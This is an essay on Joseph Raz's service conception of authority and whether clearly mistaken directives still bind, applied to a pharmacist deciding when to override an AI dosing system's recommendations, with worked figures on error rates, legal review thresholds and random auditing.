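# The clear-mistake exception: when people should override authoritative AI recommendations

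## Raz's account of authority and its possible exception for clear mistakes

Joseph Raz (1939–2022) was a legal and political philosopher best known for his account of what makes authority legitimate. He held that a legitimate authority's directive, an instruction that claims to settle what its recipient should do, replaces the recipient's own weighing of reasons. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he also considered whether such a directive might fail to bind when it is clearly wrong. Philosophers have mostly discussed this possible exception in connection with law, but it is equally relevant to people who receive recommendations from AI systems that usually judge better than they do, and who must sometimes decide whether to override one.

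Suppose a hospital pharmacist works with an AI system that recommends doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if the dose is too high. For two years the hospital has compared the system's doses with its pharmacists' doses, and the system's have brought patients into the target range more often. Tonight it recommends 1,750 mg for a patient recovering from surgery. After reading the chart, the pharmacist would have given 1,000 mg. She has good reason to follow the system in general, but this dose looks wrong to her. The system may have accounted for something in the chart that she missed, or it may have made a mistake.

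### Advice and directives

The kind of guidance the pharmacist is getting matters. Heidi Hurd's *Challenging Authority* (1991) uses an umbrella to distinguish advice, commands and requests. When someone who knows the weather advises a friend to take an umbrella, the advice is evidence of rain, which was already a reason to take one. When a mother tells her son to take his umbrella "because I told you to", she means her instruction to be reason enough, and she does not want him to weigh it against how silly he feels carrying the umbrella. A request falls in between, because it gives the hearer a new reason that he may still find too weak.

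The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) uses the terms theoretical and practical authority for the same distinction. A doctor's diagnosis gives the patient a reason to believe something, whereas a practical authority's directive gives its recipient a reason to act.

On this division, the dosing system looks like an adviser. Nobody has given it a right to command the pharmacist, and some of Raz's critics would deny it authority for that reason. They point out that a superb record does not give a financial adviser the standing to give clients orders. But *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory* (Perry, 1989) reports that Raz analysed acting on advice in the same terms as complying with an order, keeping a promise or following a rule. The pharmacist needs to know whether she does better by following the system than by deciding again herself, and she can do her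 job without settling whether an AI system could ever have a right to obedience. From here on, an "authoritative AI recommendation" means one that the user does better by following than by deciding again themselves.

### The three theses

Raz called his view the service conception. It holds that authority is legitimate when it helps people act on the reasons they already have. Authorities do this, in Raz's words as quoted by Perry, by "mediating between people and the right reasons which apply to them". In *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, David Owens summarizes the view by saying that authority moves a decision from one person to another, and that the point of letting someone else decide is that one more often does what one ought to have done anyway. Raz sets out the view in three theses.

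The dependence thesis holds that directives "should be based on reasons which already independently apply to the subjects", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it. The pharmacist already has reason to consider the patient's weight, kidney function and infection, so the recommended dose should reflect them. A system that raised doses slightly to use up the hospital's stock would violate the thesis even if the doses were often fine.

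Raz's test of legitimate authority is the normal justification thesis. Someone has authority over the pharmacist if she is likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to her by accepting his directives as binding, and trying to follow them, than by working from those reasons directly. The answer can vary with the person and the subject. Raz's example, in a passage that Hurd reproduces, is a driver with wide and reliable knowledge of cars, who may have no reason to accept the government's authority over whether his car is roadworthy, though his neighbour may have every reason to. Similarly, a dosing system could be authoritative for a newly qualified pharmacist but not for a specialist who outperforms it, and its authority could cover doses but not the choice of drug.

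Raz added other conditions, including the independence condition, which requires that deciding well on the matter be more important than deciding for oneself. Another condition, as Adriana Placani describes it in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, is that people are justified in following directives only if they can know, in the sense of forming reliable beliefs, that the authority is legitimate. Placani thinks this condition causes trouble for Raz's theory. It is at least useful for users of AI, because a system can be better than its user without the user being able to tell. The pharmacist has the hospital's two-year comparison as evidence. If she had only the vendor's brochure, she would lack grounds for treating the system as an authority, even if it were just as accurate.

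According to the preemption thesis, a directive from such an authority should replace some of the reasons the recipient would otherwise have weighed, rather than be added to them. Perry explains that weighing the directive alongside those reasons would count them twice. The system has already taken the patient's kidney function into account in arriving at 1,750 mg. If the pharmacist treats that figure as a strong consideration and then lowers it because of kidney function, she has counted it twice.

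Noam Gur's *Legal Directives and Practical Reasons* (2018) contrasts preemption with its main rival, the view that a directive is only one reason to be weighed against opposing reasons. The difference is easy to miss when the directive is weighty, because it then outweighs the opposing reasons in nearly every case. It is clearer when the recipient's own opposing reasons are also strong. They might outweigh the directive on the weighing view, whereas on Raz's view those that the directive replaces are excluded, however strong they seem to her.

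### Exclusionary reasons

Raz relies on a distinction to explain how it can be rational to leave good reasons out. Michael Moore's *Requiem for a Concept* traces this distinction from articles leading up to *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) through fifty years of nearly constant use.

Ordinary reasons for action come from interests, desires or morality. Raz called these first-order reasons, and he called reasons about other reasons second-order. The second-order reasons that matter for authority are exclusionary reasons, which are reasons to refrain from acting on some other reason. An exclusionary reason removes the other reason as a basis for action rather than outweighing it.

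Raz's illustration is a person at the end of a long and exhausting day who has to answer a business proposal before midnight. The proposal promises a good return and carries a worrying risk. She could try to work out whether the benefits exceed the risk, and she might conclude that they do. But she knows what her judgment is like in this state, so she declines. Her tiredness is no flaw in the proposal. It is a reason not to act on her assessment of the proposal, whatever the assessment turns out to be. (Hurd disputes this reading of the case, and thinks the tiredness is simply evidence that the assessment is wrong.)

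A directive from a legitimate authority works in a similar way, except that someone else's judgment is available to use instead. On Perry's account, the patient's kidneys still matter after the system recommends a dose, and if that dose is right, it is right because of them. But the pharmacist should not act on her own estimate of what the kidneys require. On this reading, Raz's theory describes a strategy for people who know that they may not know what their reasons demand, and who therefore aim at the right dose indirectly. Giuseppe Rocchè, in *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making*, relates exclusionary reasons to a wider family of theories built on that idea.

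Raz held that authority excludes acting on one's own judgment, but not forming it. "There is nothing wrong with my considering the merits of the law", he wrote in a passage Hurd cites. So the pharmacist may work out her own dose, to stay in practice or out of curiosity, as long as she does not then give it. Hurd complains that Raz was inconsistent and often wrote as if authority displaced judgment altogether. She also observes that people who may not act on their conclusions could well find it pointless or risky to reach them. Still, Raz's considered position leaves the pharmacist free to examine the AI system's recommendation closely, and she needs that freedom to notice anything odd about it.

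The other limit is scope, since a directive may exclude some reasons but not others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manager's instruction about which task to do overrides the employee's view that a different task would be more efficient, but it need not exclude the concern that the assigned task is dangerous. Likewise, the dosing system's recommendation replaces the pharmacist's view of how fast this patient will clear the drug. It does not exclude the patient's refusal of further treatment, and the pharmacist remains free to act on that refusal.

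### Why mistaken directives have to bind

Raz's account faces a difficulty because authorities sometimes make mistakes, and it requires their directives to be binding in at least some of those cases.

To see why, suppose the pharmacist has only two options, a higher dose and a lower one, and exactly one is right. The system picks correctly 90% of the time and the pharmacist 70%. She decides to follow the system unless it is wrong. Since she has no list of the cases in which it is wrong, she overrides it whenever she disagrees. She therefore always gives the dose she would have chosen on her own, because she follows the system only when it agrees with her. Her accuracy is 70%, the same as without the system.

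Suppose that her errors and the system's are independent. Out of 1,000 patients, both are right about 630, both are wrong about 30, the system alone is right about 270, and she alone is right about 70. They therefore disagree about 340 patients. Each disagreement looks to her like a mistake by the system, but in roughly four out of five the mistake is hers. If she overrides the system in all 340 cases, she spares 70 patients a wrong dose and gives a wrong dose to 270 others. Correlated errors would change the individual figures but not the net loss, which is always 200 correct doses per 1,000 patients, the gap between the two success rates.

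Raz argued that if directives did not bind when mistaken, people would lose the advantage of having "a more reliable and successful guide to right reason" (quoted in Perry). He used "right reason" to mean what the reasons really require, as opposed to what anyone believes they require.

Raz also considered a compromise. The pharmacist might give the system's view a fixed amount of extra weight but still act on her own view if the case for it seemed stronger even then. Raz rejected this, arguing that within the limits of the authority's power, one does best by "allowing the authority's judgment to pre-empt mine altogether", as Hurd quotes him. Any compromise, on his account, brings back some of the overrides, and on average those overrides do worse than following the authority. Perry accepts this for the sake of argument but remarks that it is not obviously true.

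He is right to be cautious, because the calculation so far treats the pharmacist as equally reliable on every patient. Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 patients are of a kind she knows extremely well, and that she is right about 98 of those and about 602 of the other 900. Her overall rate is still 70%, and the system is right 90% of the time in both groups. If she follows the system for the 900 and her own judgment for the 100, she can expect 810 plus 98, or 908, correct doses, compared with 900 if she always defers. This small gain depends entirely on her being able to tell which patients belong to the 100. If she also trusts her own judgment on a few hundred of the others, she can expect to do worse than if she had always deferred. The system's better track record therefore shows that she should not override it at every disagreement, but it leaves open whether she should do so in some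 recognisable class of cases, and clear mistakes are a natural candidate.

### Jurisdictional, great and clear mistakes

On pages 60 to 62 of *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz asked which mistakes, if any, release the subject from the duty to obey. He first separated jurisdictional mistakes, which concern the limits of an authority's power, from all others. Nearly all authorities have limited powers, and mistakes about those limits "render their decisions void", as Hurd quotes him.

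Suppose the hospital tested the dosing system on adults and adopted it for adults, and one night it produces a dose for a newborn. That recommendation has no authority, even if the dose is exactly right, because the two-year comparison gave the pharmacist grounds for following the system only with adult patients.

Other mistakes fall within the authority's jurisdiction, such as a wrong dose for an adult. Raz needed directives with these mistakes to remain binding, for the reason shown by the arithmetic. He also needed a reasonably sharp boundary between the two sorts of mistake, and Perry reports that he said so. If a system exceeded its powers whenever it got the dose wrong, every wrong recommendation would be void. The pharmacist would then have to work out each dose to learn whether the recommendation counted, and she would be back at 70%.

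Raz distinguished great mistakes from clear ones. A great mistake has a large effect, while a clear mistake is one that somebody can recognise without going through the reasoning behind the directive. A mistake can have either property without the other. Raz drew this distinction in reply to the objection that a directive may bind despite ordinary errors but not when it is disastrously wrong. He argued that people who say this tend to confuse the two properties.

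Raz's example, which Hurd reproduces, is the addition of thirty numbers. If twenty-nine invoices are for whole dollars and one is for $41.50, a total of $18,236 must be wrong, because a column with a single fraction in it cannot add up to a whole number. A person can see this by looking down the cents, without adding anything. Raz's stipulation that exactly one item has a fraction matters, because two items ending in 50 cents would add up to a whole number of dollars. The mistake is clear even though it may be as small as 50 cents.

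Suppose instead that the one invoice with cents was for exactly $41, and that the true total is $15,236 while the page still shows $18,236. The total is off by $3,000, but nothing on the page reveals the error. Finding it requires adding up the column again, which is the work the total was supposed to save.

Large errors can also be easy to see. If every invoice had been for less than $500, no total above $15,000 could have been right, and an error of thousands would show at once. In both quick checks, the reader notices that the total lacks a property every correct answer must have. This takes far less work than finding the correct answer, but it also gives the reader much less information. The missing 50 cents proves that the total is wrong, but the reader still doesn't know the right total, or even whether the error is only 50 cents, since whoever did the sum may have dropped other items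 too. When there are only two options, ruling out one leaves the other, but a person who catches a clear mistake in a dose or a sum still has to get the right figure from somewhere.

Applied to the dosing system, the two properties give four kinds of case.

| | Great | Small |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | The system recommends 17,500 mg in a single dose, ten times what it should be. No ordinary dose comes anywhere near that. | The system recommends two doses of 1,000 mg a day and prints a daily total of 2,010 mg. |
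| **Not clear** | The system recommends 1,750 mg, a dose within the usual range, having relied on a blood test from before the operation. The patient's kidneys can now handle little more than half of it. | The system recommends 1,250 mg where 1,200 mg would have suited the patient very slightly better. |

Whether a mistake is clear depends partly on who is looking. Any pharmacist would immediately see that the 17,500 mg dose is wrong, but the number might mean nothing to the patient's family. Whether the mistake is great depends on its effect on the patient, even if nobody notices it.

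The pharmacist's problem from the start of the night belongs in the bottom row, if it belongs in the table at all. The system recommended 1,750 mg, and she would have given 1,000 mg. She may be right, and the patient may be in real danger. But she reached her view by weighing the reasons again herself, so she has found a disagreement rather than a clear mistake in Raz's sense. If she had noticed the date on the blood test, that would be closer to a clear mistake, because she could have seen that something had gone wrong without estimating a dose herself.

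### What Raz commits himself to

Raz denied that authorities generally lose their power to bind through "significant mistakes which are not clear", in the words that Hurd quotes. That covers the lower left of the table, so the pharmacist should still follow a dose that will injure the patient if only a fresh calculation could expose the error. This result is uncomfortable, but it follows from her position because she cannot tell that case apart from the many others in which her own figure is the wrong one. The word "generally" leaves room for authorities with narrower terms. For example, a contract may allow either party to reopen a valuation that turns out to be off by more than a tenth.

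Raz made only a conditional claim about clear mistakes. Even if clearly wrong directives do not bind, he argued, authority can still mediate between people and their reasons. "Establishing that something is clearly wrong does not require going through the underlying reasoning", he wrote, so a person can watch for clear mistakes and otherwise leave the weighing to the authority.

Perry and Hurd disagree about whether Raz makes an exception for clear mistakes. Perry writes that Raz "declines to say" whether legitimate authorities are limited in this way. Hurd attributes the limit to Raz, saying that clear mistakes defeat an authority's legitimacy and mistakes that are laborious to discover do not. Perry's reading is better, and Hurd's own quotation from Raz helps to show it. In it, Raz denies that large, hidden mistakes release the subject. A reader could easily infer that clear mistakes do,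 but that does not follow, and Raz does not claim it. He certainly never says that a mistake releases the subject because it is large.

Perry and Hurd also differ about what a clear mistake would invalidate. On Perry's reading, the individual directive fails to bind, while Hurd speaks of the legitimacy of the authority itself. On the first reading, the pharmacist rejects the 17,500 mg recommendation but keeps using the system; on the second, she has grounds to stop relying on it. Hurd attributes to Raz the view that some laws are so immoral that no government that issues them could be legitimate. Yet Raz also thought that a person might do best by always obeying a just government's directives, "including those [directives] which are morally reprehensible". Neither remark settles what to do about one plainly wrong directive from an authority that is still, on the whole, better than its subject.

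Raz's account clearly implies that the pharmacist should follow the system in the cases in the bottom row of the table, but it doesn't settle the cases in the top row. Raz could leave those open because he was defending authority against the charge that a limit of this kind would force people to redo its work. To answer that charge, he only needed to show that authority could survive the exception if there is one.

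## Whether the exception undoes authority or only limits it

Raz needed people to be able to watch for clear mistakes without redoing the work they had handed to an authority. Two of his critics doubt that this can work. Hurd thinks watching for clear mistakes catches too little, because an authority can be badly unreliable without ever making one. Gur (2018) thinks any exception strong enough to catch the wrongs that matter lets the excluded reasons back in. In 1989, before either criticism appeared, Perry proposed a way of limiting deference. It answers much of Gur's objection but hardly any of Hurd's, which calls for a different remedy.

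### Hurd's calculator

Hurd begins with a driver waiting at a red light at 2 a.m. on a clear night, with nothing else moving on the boulevard. If people should act on the reasons as they see them, this driver should go, but the light seems to rule that out. Raz would tell her to wait if the authority behind the light is legitimate. Hurd asks how the driver could know that it is.

Hurd argues that the driver has to weigh the reasons in each case and compare her result with the directive to find out whether the authority's directives match her reasons better than her own judgments would. But submitting to the authority bars her from weighing them. Since submission is rational only if the authority is legitimate, and only weighing can show that it is, Hurd concludes that nobody can rationally submit to a practical authority.

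She makes the same argument about jurisdiction, but less convincingly. She assumes that an authority stays within its powers only when its directives rest on the reasons that already apply to the person it directs, and checking that would require weighing those reasons. Many limits are much simpler to check. The pharmacist can read the date of birth and see that a newborn falls outside a dosing system adopted for adults.

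In footnote 44 of her article, Hurd challenges the idea that the exception for clear mistakes lets people monitor an authority without redoing its work. Raz had illustrated clear mistakes with a sum of thirty numbers, so she imagines a calculator that goes wrong only "when the going gets tough". It adds short columns of small numbers perfectly but miscalculates when the figures are large and the computations long, and its display shows no sign of the error. A user who watches only for clear mistakes will never see one and will go on trusting the calculator indefinitely.

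Suppose someone uses this calculator for 1,000 sums, of which 100 are hard, and it gets half of the hard ones wrong. It is right 95% of the time and has never made a clear mistake, but people buy calculators mainly for the hard sums. Hurd points out that nobody would judge a calculator's accuracy on difficult sums by its accuracy on easy ones. Likewise, a government could avoid every blatant error and still pass laws that regularly fail its citizens in ways that are hard to see. In both cases, someone has to redo the work to find the errors.

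Raz could fairly reply that he only asked whether a clear mistake might release people from an authority that was already legitimate, and that he never offered the absence of clear mistakes as proof of legitimacy. That reply defends his argument about the exception, but it doesn't answer Hurd's question, because we still need some other way to show that the authority deserves to be followed.

Hurd also rejects the obvious candidate, a trial period such as the hospital's two-year comparison. The comparison, she says, "must last as long as does the claim" to authority, because a good record so far does not show that the next directive will be good. Her point is about governments, but it applies more strongly to software, because a legislature rarely changes all its members at once, while a vendor can replace the dosing system overnight with a version the hospital has never compared with anything.

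### Gur on wrongs that nobody can list in advance

Hurd also considers a less strict version of Raz's view, on which directives carry unstated exceptions, much as promises do. Someone who promises to meet a friend for lunch doesn't mean to come even if disaster strikes. But it is hard to tell when an exception applies. If it applies whenever the directive conflicts with the balance of reasons, the directive never changes what anyone should do. But if it applies only in some of those cases, people have to weigh the reasons to find out whether they are in one.

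Gur reaches a similar conclusion in three steps. Even competent, well-informed authorities make mistakes, and even good rules give bad results in some circumstances, so a legitimate authority will occasionally direct people to do wrong. Some of these wrongs will be so grave and obvious that a moral agent must refuse, and nobody can describe all such cases in advance. Instead of listing them, a defender of Raz can write a broad limit into the authority's powers, but whether a case falls under the limit will then depend on the weight of the reasons for and against complying. Gur argues that exclusionary reasons cannot coherently depend on those weights, since their whole function is to stop people from acting on them.

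Suppose the hospital tries to write down its exceptions. Pharmacists may override the system if a dose is more than twice the usual maximum, or if the patient has refused treatment. Then a supplier fails and the pharmacy has enough vancomycin for only ten patients. The system keeps recommending full courses for the first ten on its list, even though two of them would do nearly as well on another drug and the eleventh patient has no alternative. Neither exception covers this, so the hospital adds a third, for recommendations that would be seriously wrong to follow. The pharmacist can apply that one only by considering what each patient stands to lose.

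One reply is that Raz's possible exception depends on how clear a mistake is, not on its weight. This works for many errors. A pharmacist who sees a dose of 17,500 mg can compare it with ordinary doses without balancing reasons. The reply works less well for the moral wrongs Gur has in mind, because these are usually obvious only when the reasons against them are much heavier than the reasons for them. A person who sees this at a glance is still comparing the weight of reasons. Gur's argument is therefore strongest when a directive is morally outrageous, and weaker when the directive fails a quick factual check.

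Another way to keep the weights out is to treat a clearly wrong directive as beyond the authority's powers, like the dose for the newborn. Raz came close to this in a 1989 reply to his critics, where he suggested that the question he had left open was whether a clear mistake takes a directive outside the authority's jurisdiction. Regan (1990), in *Reasons, Authority, and the Meaning of "Obey"*, reports this reply and rejects it. People do not normally think that a mistake of judgment, even a clear one, removes jurisdiction. The case is also, by assumption, of a kind that the authority usually decides better than the individual, so Regan argues that if Raz's test ever gives an authority jurisdiction, it should do so here.

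Regan holds that most directives, apart from those that help people coordinate, are "indicative" reasons, meaning that they are signs of what other reasons require and have no importance of their own. This makes the exception easy to explain. A fuel gauge gives a driver a reason to stop for petrol only because it tracks what is in the tank. Once she sees that the needle is stuck, she has no reason to act on the reading, and she doesn't need to ask how far the gauge's authority extends. A dosing system is much more like a gauge than a parliament, so this explanation seems the most natural one for AI recommendations.

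### Perry's epistemic threshold

Perry treats following an authority as a strategy for people who are unsure what their reasons require. Someone who is certain beyond doubt that the authority has made a mistake is no longer unsure, so the strategy gives her no reason to follow that directive. She might have another reason to follow it, but then she is not treating it as authoritative in Raz's sense. Since certainty comes in degrees, the limit could also be lower than complete certainty. The possibilities range from deferring only when she has no opinion of her own to deferring however sure she is that the authority is wrong. Perry calls the point at which she should stop deferring the epistemic threshold, and he thinks it can vary with the person, the authority and the type of decision.

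A typical clear mistake, on his analysis, has two features. It is easy to notice that there may be a mistake, and someone who notices this can then be fairly certain that there is one. A case can have one feature without the other. The pharmacist might see immediately that tonight's dose is 50% larger than yesterday's, without knowing whether the system had good grounds for raising it. Or she might spend an hour tracing an odd result to a blood sample that carried another patient's label, and then have no doubt that there was a mistake. The threshold depends only on how certain she is, not on how long she took to become certain. So the mislabelled sample would justify an override, but the larger dose alone would not.

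Perry also corrects Raz on how people recognise clear mistakes. He thinks they can do so without going through all of the underlying reasoning, but need at least some familiarity with it. To recognise 17,500 mg of vancomycin as absurd, the pharmacist has to know roughly how much people take, but she does not have to estimate how fast this patient's kidneys will clear it. The exception does let some of the excluded reasoning back in, as Gur objects, but a small part of it can be enough, and people can still leave the rest to the authority.

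Perry suggests that the threshold might be fairly low if the authority is only moderately better than the subject and is sometimes erratic. To see why, consider an example with invented numbers. Suppose a warning sign, such as a dose that looks too high for the chart, appears with 60% of the system's wrong doses and 5% of its right ones. The pharmacist overrides the system whenever she sees the sign, and her own dose is right 70% of the time.

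If the system gets 100 doses wrong out of 1,000, she will see the sign with 60 wrong doses and 45 right ones. She corrects about 42 of the wrong ones and spoils about 14 of the right ones, so her overrides help. If a better system gets only 10 wrong, she sees the sign with 6 wrong doses and about 50 right ones, corrects 4, and spoils 15. Her overrides now do harm, though the sign and her skill are the same. If the original system's errors are erratic enough for the sign to appear with 90 of the 100 wrong doses, she corrects 63 and still spoils only about 14. The same doubt is therefore a stronger reason to override when the authority is less accurate or its errors tend to look odd.

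These figures also leave out the extra work of a low threshold, which requires the pharmacist to examine more recommendations and to examine them more closely. Perry accepts that, to save time and effort, a person might reasonably adopt a higher threshold than accuracy alone would justify.

He names two kinds of reason. A pure exclusionary reason requires deference, within the authority's powers, even from someone certain the authority is wrong. An epistemically bounded reason requires deference only up to the threshold. Below the threshold, the authority's judgment completely replaces the subject's, which differs from giving the authority's judgment a fixed amount of extra weight, the approach Raz rejected.

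Perry thinks that Raz's account of authority survives this change almost intact, since Raz's own test of legitimacy could favour a threshold below complete certainty. He finds the change harder to reconcile with exclusionary reasons, which are meant to let people act without knowing the reasoning behind a directive. Someone who relies on a threshold needs to know some of that reasoning, perhaps a great deal. Perry therefore puts epistemically bounded reasons in a category of their own. This seems right. An authority with a threshold still decides most cases for its subjects, but they can no longer obey it without knowing any of its reasoning.

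Philosophers still disagree about whether Raz needs exclusionary reasons at all. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that people never actually need them in deliberation. If that is correct, the pharmacist follows the system for ordinary reasons, such as its track record. She still has to decide how sure she must be that the system is mistaken before she departs from it.

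### Thresholds in law

Perry's main example of a working threshold is the way courts review specialised public tribunals, such as labour boards. Legislatures create these bodies largely for their expertise, so judges have the kind of reason to defer that Raz describes. For a long time, courts tried to limit this deference by separating errors about a tribunal's powers from errors on the merits. The distinction proved very hard to draw, because a statute typically says that a tribunal may do something if some condition holds, and deciding whether it holds can look like either kind of question. If a board may protect "employees", for example, its ruling that newspaper sellers are employees could be seen as deciding a question about its own powers or one on the merits. Courts that tried to sort such conditions into the two categories ended up controlling some topics totally and others not at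 all, with an arbitrary line between them.

Many courts moved to a test of reasonableness instead. Under this test, a judge lets a decision stand even if she thinks it is wrong, as long as she can regard it as reasonable. Perry asks what "wrong but reasonable" could mean, except that she believes the tribunal erred but sees a real chance that she is the one who is mistaken. On this reading, the test sets an epistemic threshold for overturning a decision. A pure exclusionary reason would rule out such a threshold, because the judge would have to uphold any decision within the tribunal's powers, however sure she was that it was wrong.

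Courts also move the threshold. Where judges consider themselves better placed than the tribunal, they may substitute their own answer. The US Supreme Court did something like this for a whole class of questions in *Loper Bright* (2024), when it ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Perry notes a reason for deference besides accuracy, since a tribunal might be unable to function as an independent body if courts quashed its decisions too often. Universities use a similar rule when they let an appeal committee reverse a refusal of tenure only if it was manifestly wrong.

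English law has a famously demanding version of the exception. In the *Wednesbury* case, Lord Greene held that a court could strike down a conclusion "so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could ever have come to it". Courts have never settled exactly what that means. In *Wednesbury Unreasonableness* (2023), Adam Perry (not the Perry of the epistemic threshold) proposes that a decision is unreasonable when the court's evidence entitles the court to conclude that the decision was wrong on the evidence the authority had. This test also depends on what the reviewer can justifiably conclude. But it would be too narrow for the pharmacist. If the system never received this morning's blood test, its dose may have been right on the evidence it had, and she should still not give it.

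Military law applies a threshold to people who have much less time and information. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute (1998), the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a person who commits a crime under orders can escape responsibility only if he was legally obliged to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. A soldier who obeys a manifestly unlawful order therefore has no defence even if he noticed nothing wrong with it. In this respect Article 33 is stricter than Perry's threshold, which depends on how convinced the individual is.

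The article also classifies all orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful. For war crimes, it leaves "manifestly" undefined. This is roughly what we would expect from Gur's argument. The drafters could name a few categories in advance, but for everything else they needed a general standard that someone has to apply to each case.

An order can be seriously wrong without being manifestly unlawful. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, considers bomber pilots whose superiors ordered them to bomb civilian populations near the end of the Second World War. The pilots had heard a coherent rationale, that the cruelty of the raids would end the war sooner and save lives overall. Quigley thinks people should reject this rationale, but accepts that a pilot could not dismiss it the way he could dismiss an order to bomb a neutral city. Soldiers also normally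 defer on questions of proportionality. Yet it seems very odd to hold that a pilot should not even think about whether the raids were proportionate.

In Jewish law, whether someone should defy an authority depends partly on what they can prove. *Erroneous rulings*, a chapter in *Windows onto Jewish Legal Culture*, edited by Hanina Ben-Menahem, Arye Edrei and Neil Hecht, compares two passages of the Mishnah, the early rabbinic code. In one, a qualified scholar who follows a high court ruling despite knowing it is mistaken must bring an offering to atone. In the other, a "rebellious elder" who instructs people to act against the high court's decision faces death, although he may still teach his opinion as theory. The chapter reconciles them by arguing that the scholar has found a demonstrable error about settled law, whereas the elder disagrees about an open question on which neither side can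 prove its case. Some modern scholars think the passages conflict. On the chapter's reading, the pharmacist who would have given 1,000 mg instead of 1,750 mg is in the elder's position, however strongly she disagrees.

### Auditing a sample

None of these thresholds would detect the errors of Hurd's calculator, because each depends on somebody suspecting a particular result, and the calculator's wrong answers look just like its right ones. A defender of authority needs some other way to detect hidden errors.

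Hurd says that comparison must last as long as the authority's claim, and that people must judge the reasons for themselves "at each decision". She treats these demands as one, but a defender can separate them. The argument about trial periods supports the first but does not show that anyone has to check every case. A hospital could keep checking a small random sample of the system's recommendations for as long as it uses the system, without checking the rest.

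Suppose the hospital picks 300 recommendations at random and works out the right dose for each. If the system's true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. With a higher error rate, the chance would be lower. So if the hospital finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. If the system makes 10,000 recommendations a year, the hospital has checked 3% of them.

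Raz's test of legitimacy is easier to pass than that, because the system only has to do better than the pharmacist, who is right 70% of the time. If it were no better than her, it would get 45 or more right in fewer than one in a thousand samples of 50. A well-chosen sample of 50 could therefore show that she should generally defer to it, although estimating its error rate precisely would take many more checks.

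An audit also does not violate the authority it tests, since Raz excluded only acting on one's own judgment. The result helps decide whether to keep using the system, and the patient can still receive the recommended dose in the meantime. Someone else can also do the checking. A pharmacist can meet the knowability condition that Placani discusses by reading the results of a competent audit, without calculating any doses.

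For the reply to work, the sample has to be random, since a pharmacist who checks only the doses that look strange will miss the errors Hurd is worried about. The system must also stay the same, so an update restarts the count. Most importantly, the auditors need a way to establish the right answer. Comparing the system's dose with the pharmacist's would only show how often they disagree, and when they do, she is usually wrong. The hospital can measure the drug in the patient's blood the next day, and someone can check a calculator by redoing the sum slowly. It is much less obvious how to check whether a law is right, so the reply works better for many AI systems than for the governments Hurd was writing about.

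Random sampling can also miss errors concentrated in a small group of patients, like those in her example. Suppose that 1% of patients have kidneys whose function changes from day to day, and that the system gets half of these patients wrong and everyone else right. Its overall error rate is 0.5%. A random sample of 300 would include only about three such patients and would have a 22% chance of containing no errors. The hospital could then truthfully report that the error rate was below 1%, while half of these patients were getting the wrong dose.

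The hospital therefore has to sample the hard cases separately, and it needs 300 clean results from that group to get the same assurance about them. With 10,000 recommendations a year, only about 100 will be for such patients, and 100 clean results would show only that the error rate among them is below about 3%. The hospital might do best to check all of them. Hurd is right about that group, and the pharmacists have to redo the work, but they are still spared it for the other 99% of patients. This assumes that somebody knows which cases are hard for the system. With a calculator, the length of the sum is a good guide, but an AI system may fail on cases that look routine to a person, and a hospital that groups patients by what its staff find difficult could miss them.

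An audit can easily miss rare disasters. If one recommendation in 1,000 is lethally wrong, a random sample of 300 will miss the problem about 74% of the time, and the hospital would need about 30,000 clean results to put the rate below one in 10,000. The exception for clear mistakes is useful again here, because a person watching for them can stop a rare but obvious error, such as the 17,500 mg dose. An audit can measure hidden errors that are fairly common, but neither safeguard gives much protection against errors that are both rare and hidden, even lethal ones.

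### A disposition or a habit

Perry keeps Raz's picture of someone who defers completely until she reaches a limit. Gur and Quigley both think people would do better with a different attitude to authority.

Gur rejects preemption, but he also rejects simply weighing each directive against other reasons. He draws on psychology to argue that people weigh badly in predictable ways. They overrate their own abilities, favour conclusions that suit them, give too much weight to what comes easily to mind, and put near benefits ahead of distant ones. They are also poor at seeing these biases in themselves. A driver who is late for work and weighs the speed limit against her own skill at the wheel will probably get the answer she wants. Since the problem lies partly in her motives, Gur thinks the solution must also work on her motives.

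Gur proposes that people living under a reasonably just and well-functioning legal system have reason to adopt a law-abiding attitude, which includes a settled disposition to comply. This disposition doesn't exclude any reasons from consideration. It is strong enough to resist ordinary temptation, but a grave and manifest wrong can still override it. Gur adds that Raz's test of legitimacy is incomplete because it compares only treating directives as binding with following one's reasons directly, and a disposition to comply may be better than both.

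His argument is about law, and nobody owes a dosing system comparable loyalty, but his point about bias still applies. A pharmacist who vividly remembers the one patient she saved by overriding the system, and has never heard about the several she harmed by doing so, will be too willing to override it the next time she disagrees. A settled reluctance to override would help correct for this. How strong it should be depends on how far such memories distort her judgment, which is an empirical question.

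Quigley's alternative starts from what he calls suspicious errors, which are neither obvious nor hidden. In one of his examples, a government has restricted travel between districts during a pandemic. A man's sick relative lives a few streets away, just across a boundary, and is not getting proper care. The man has no special knowledge of epidemics, and the policy is sound, but he knows something about his own case that the people who drew the boundary could not have known. Quigley calls this accidental expertise, and because it can turn up anywhere, nobody can specify in advance the areas in which a given person should defer.

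Another example is the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's advice in early 2020 that masks were useful for medical staff but not for the general public. People without medical training could see that this did not make sense and that worries about supply explained it better. Quigley argues that in such cases a person should stop and think about everything she knows, including how reliable the authority has been, before deferring to the directive or rejecting it.

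For this purpose he recommends a habit of obedience in place of exclusionary reasons. A habit is automatic, but people can train it, and unusual circumstances interrupt it. Most commuters take the same route to work without thinking until they come upon a construction site, and then they consider all the alternatives. Someone with a habit of obedience would similarly follow directives without deliberating until something surprised her, after which she could consider any reason for or against obeying. She might still defer because she knew too little to do better. Quigley suggests that she might disobey only if she were, say, more than 75% confident, to allow for her own biases. That amounts to an epistemic threshold, except that the habit also determines when she starts deliberating.

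Raz's objection to giving an authority a fixed amount of extra weight also applies to this 75% rule. Quigley replies that the objection assumes the person deciding has no other relevant information. Often she is so confident because she has such information, which is a good reason to think she is more likely than the authority to be right in this case. The man with the sick relative, for example, has relevant information that the public health authorities lack, so he isn't simply disagreeing with them about travel.

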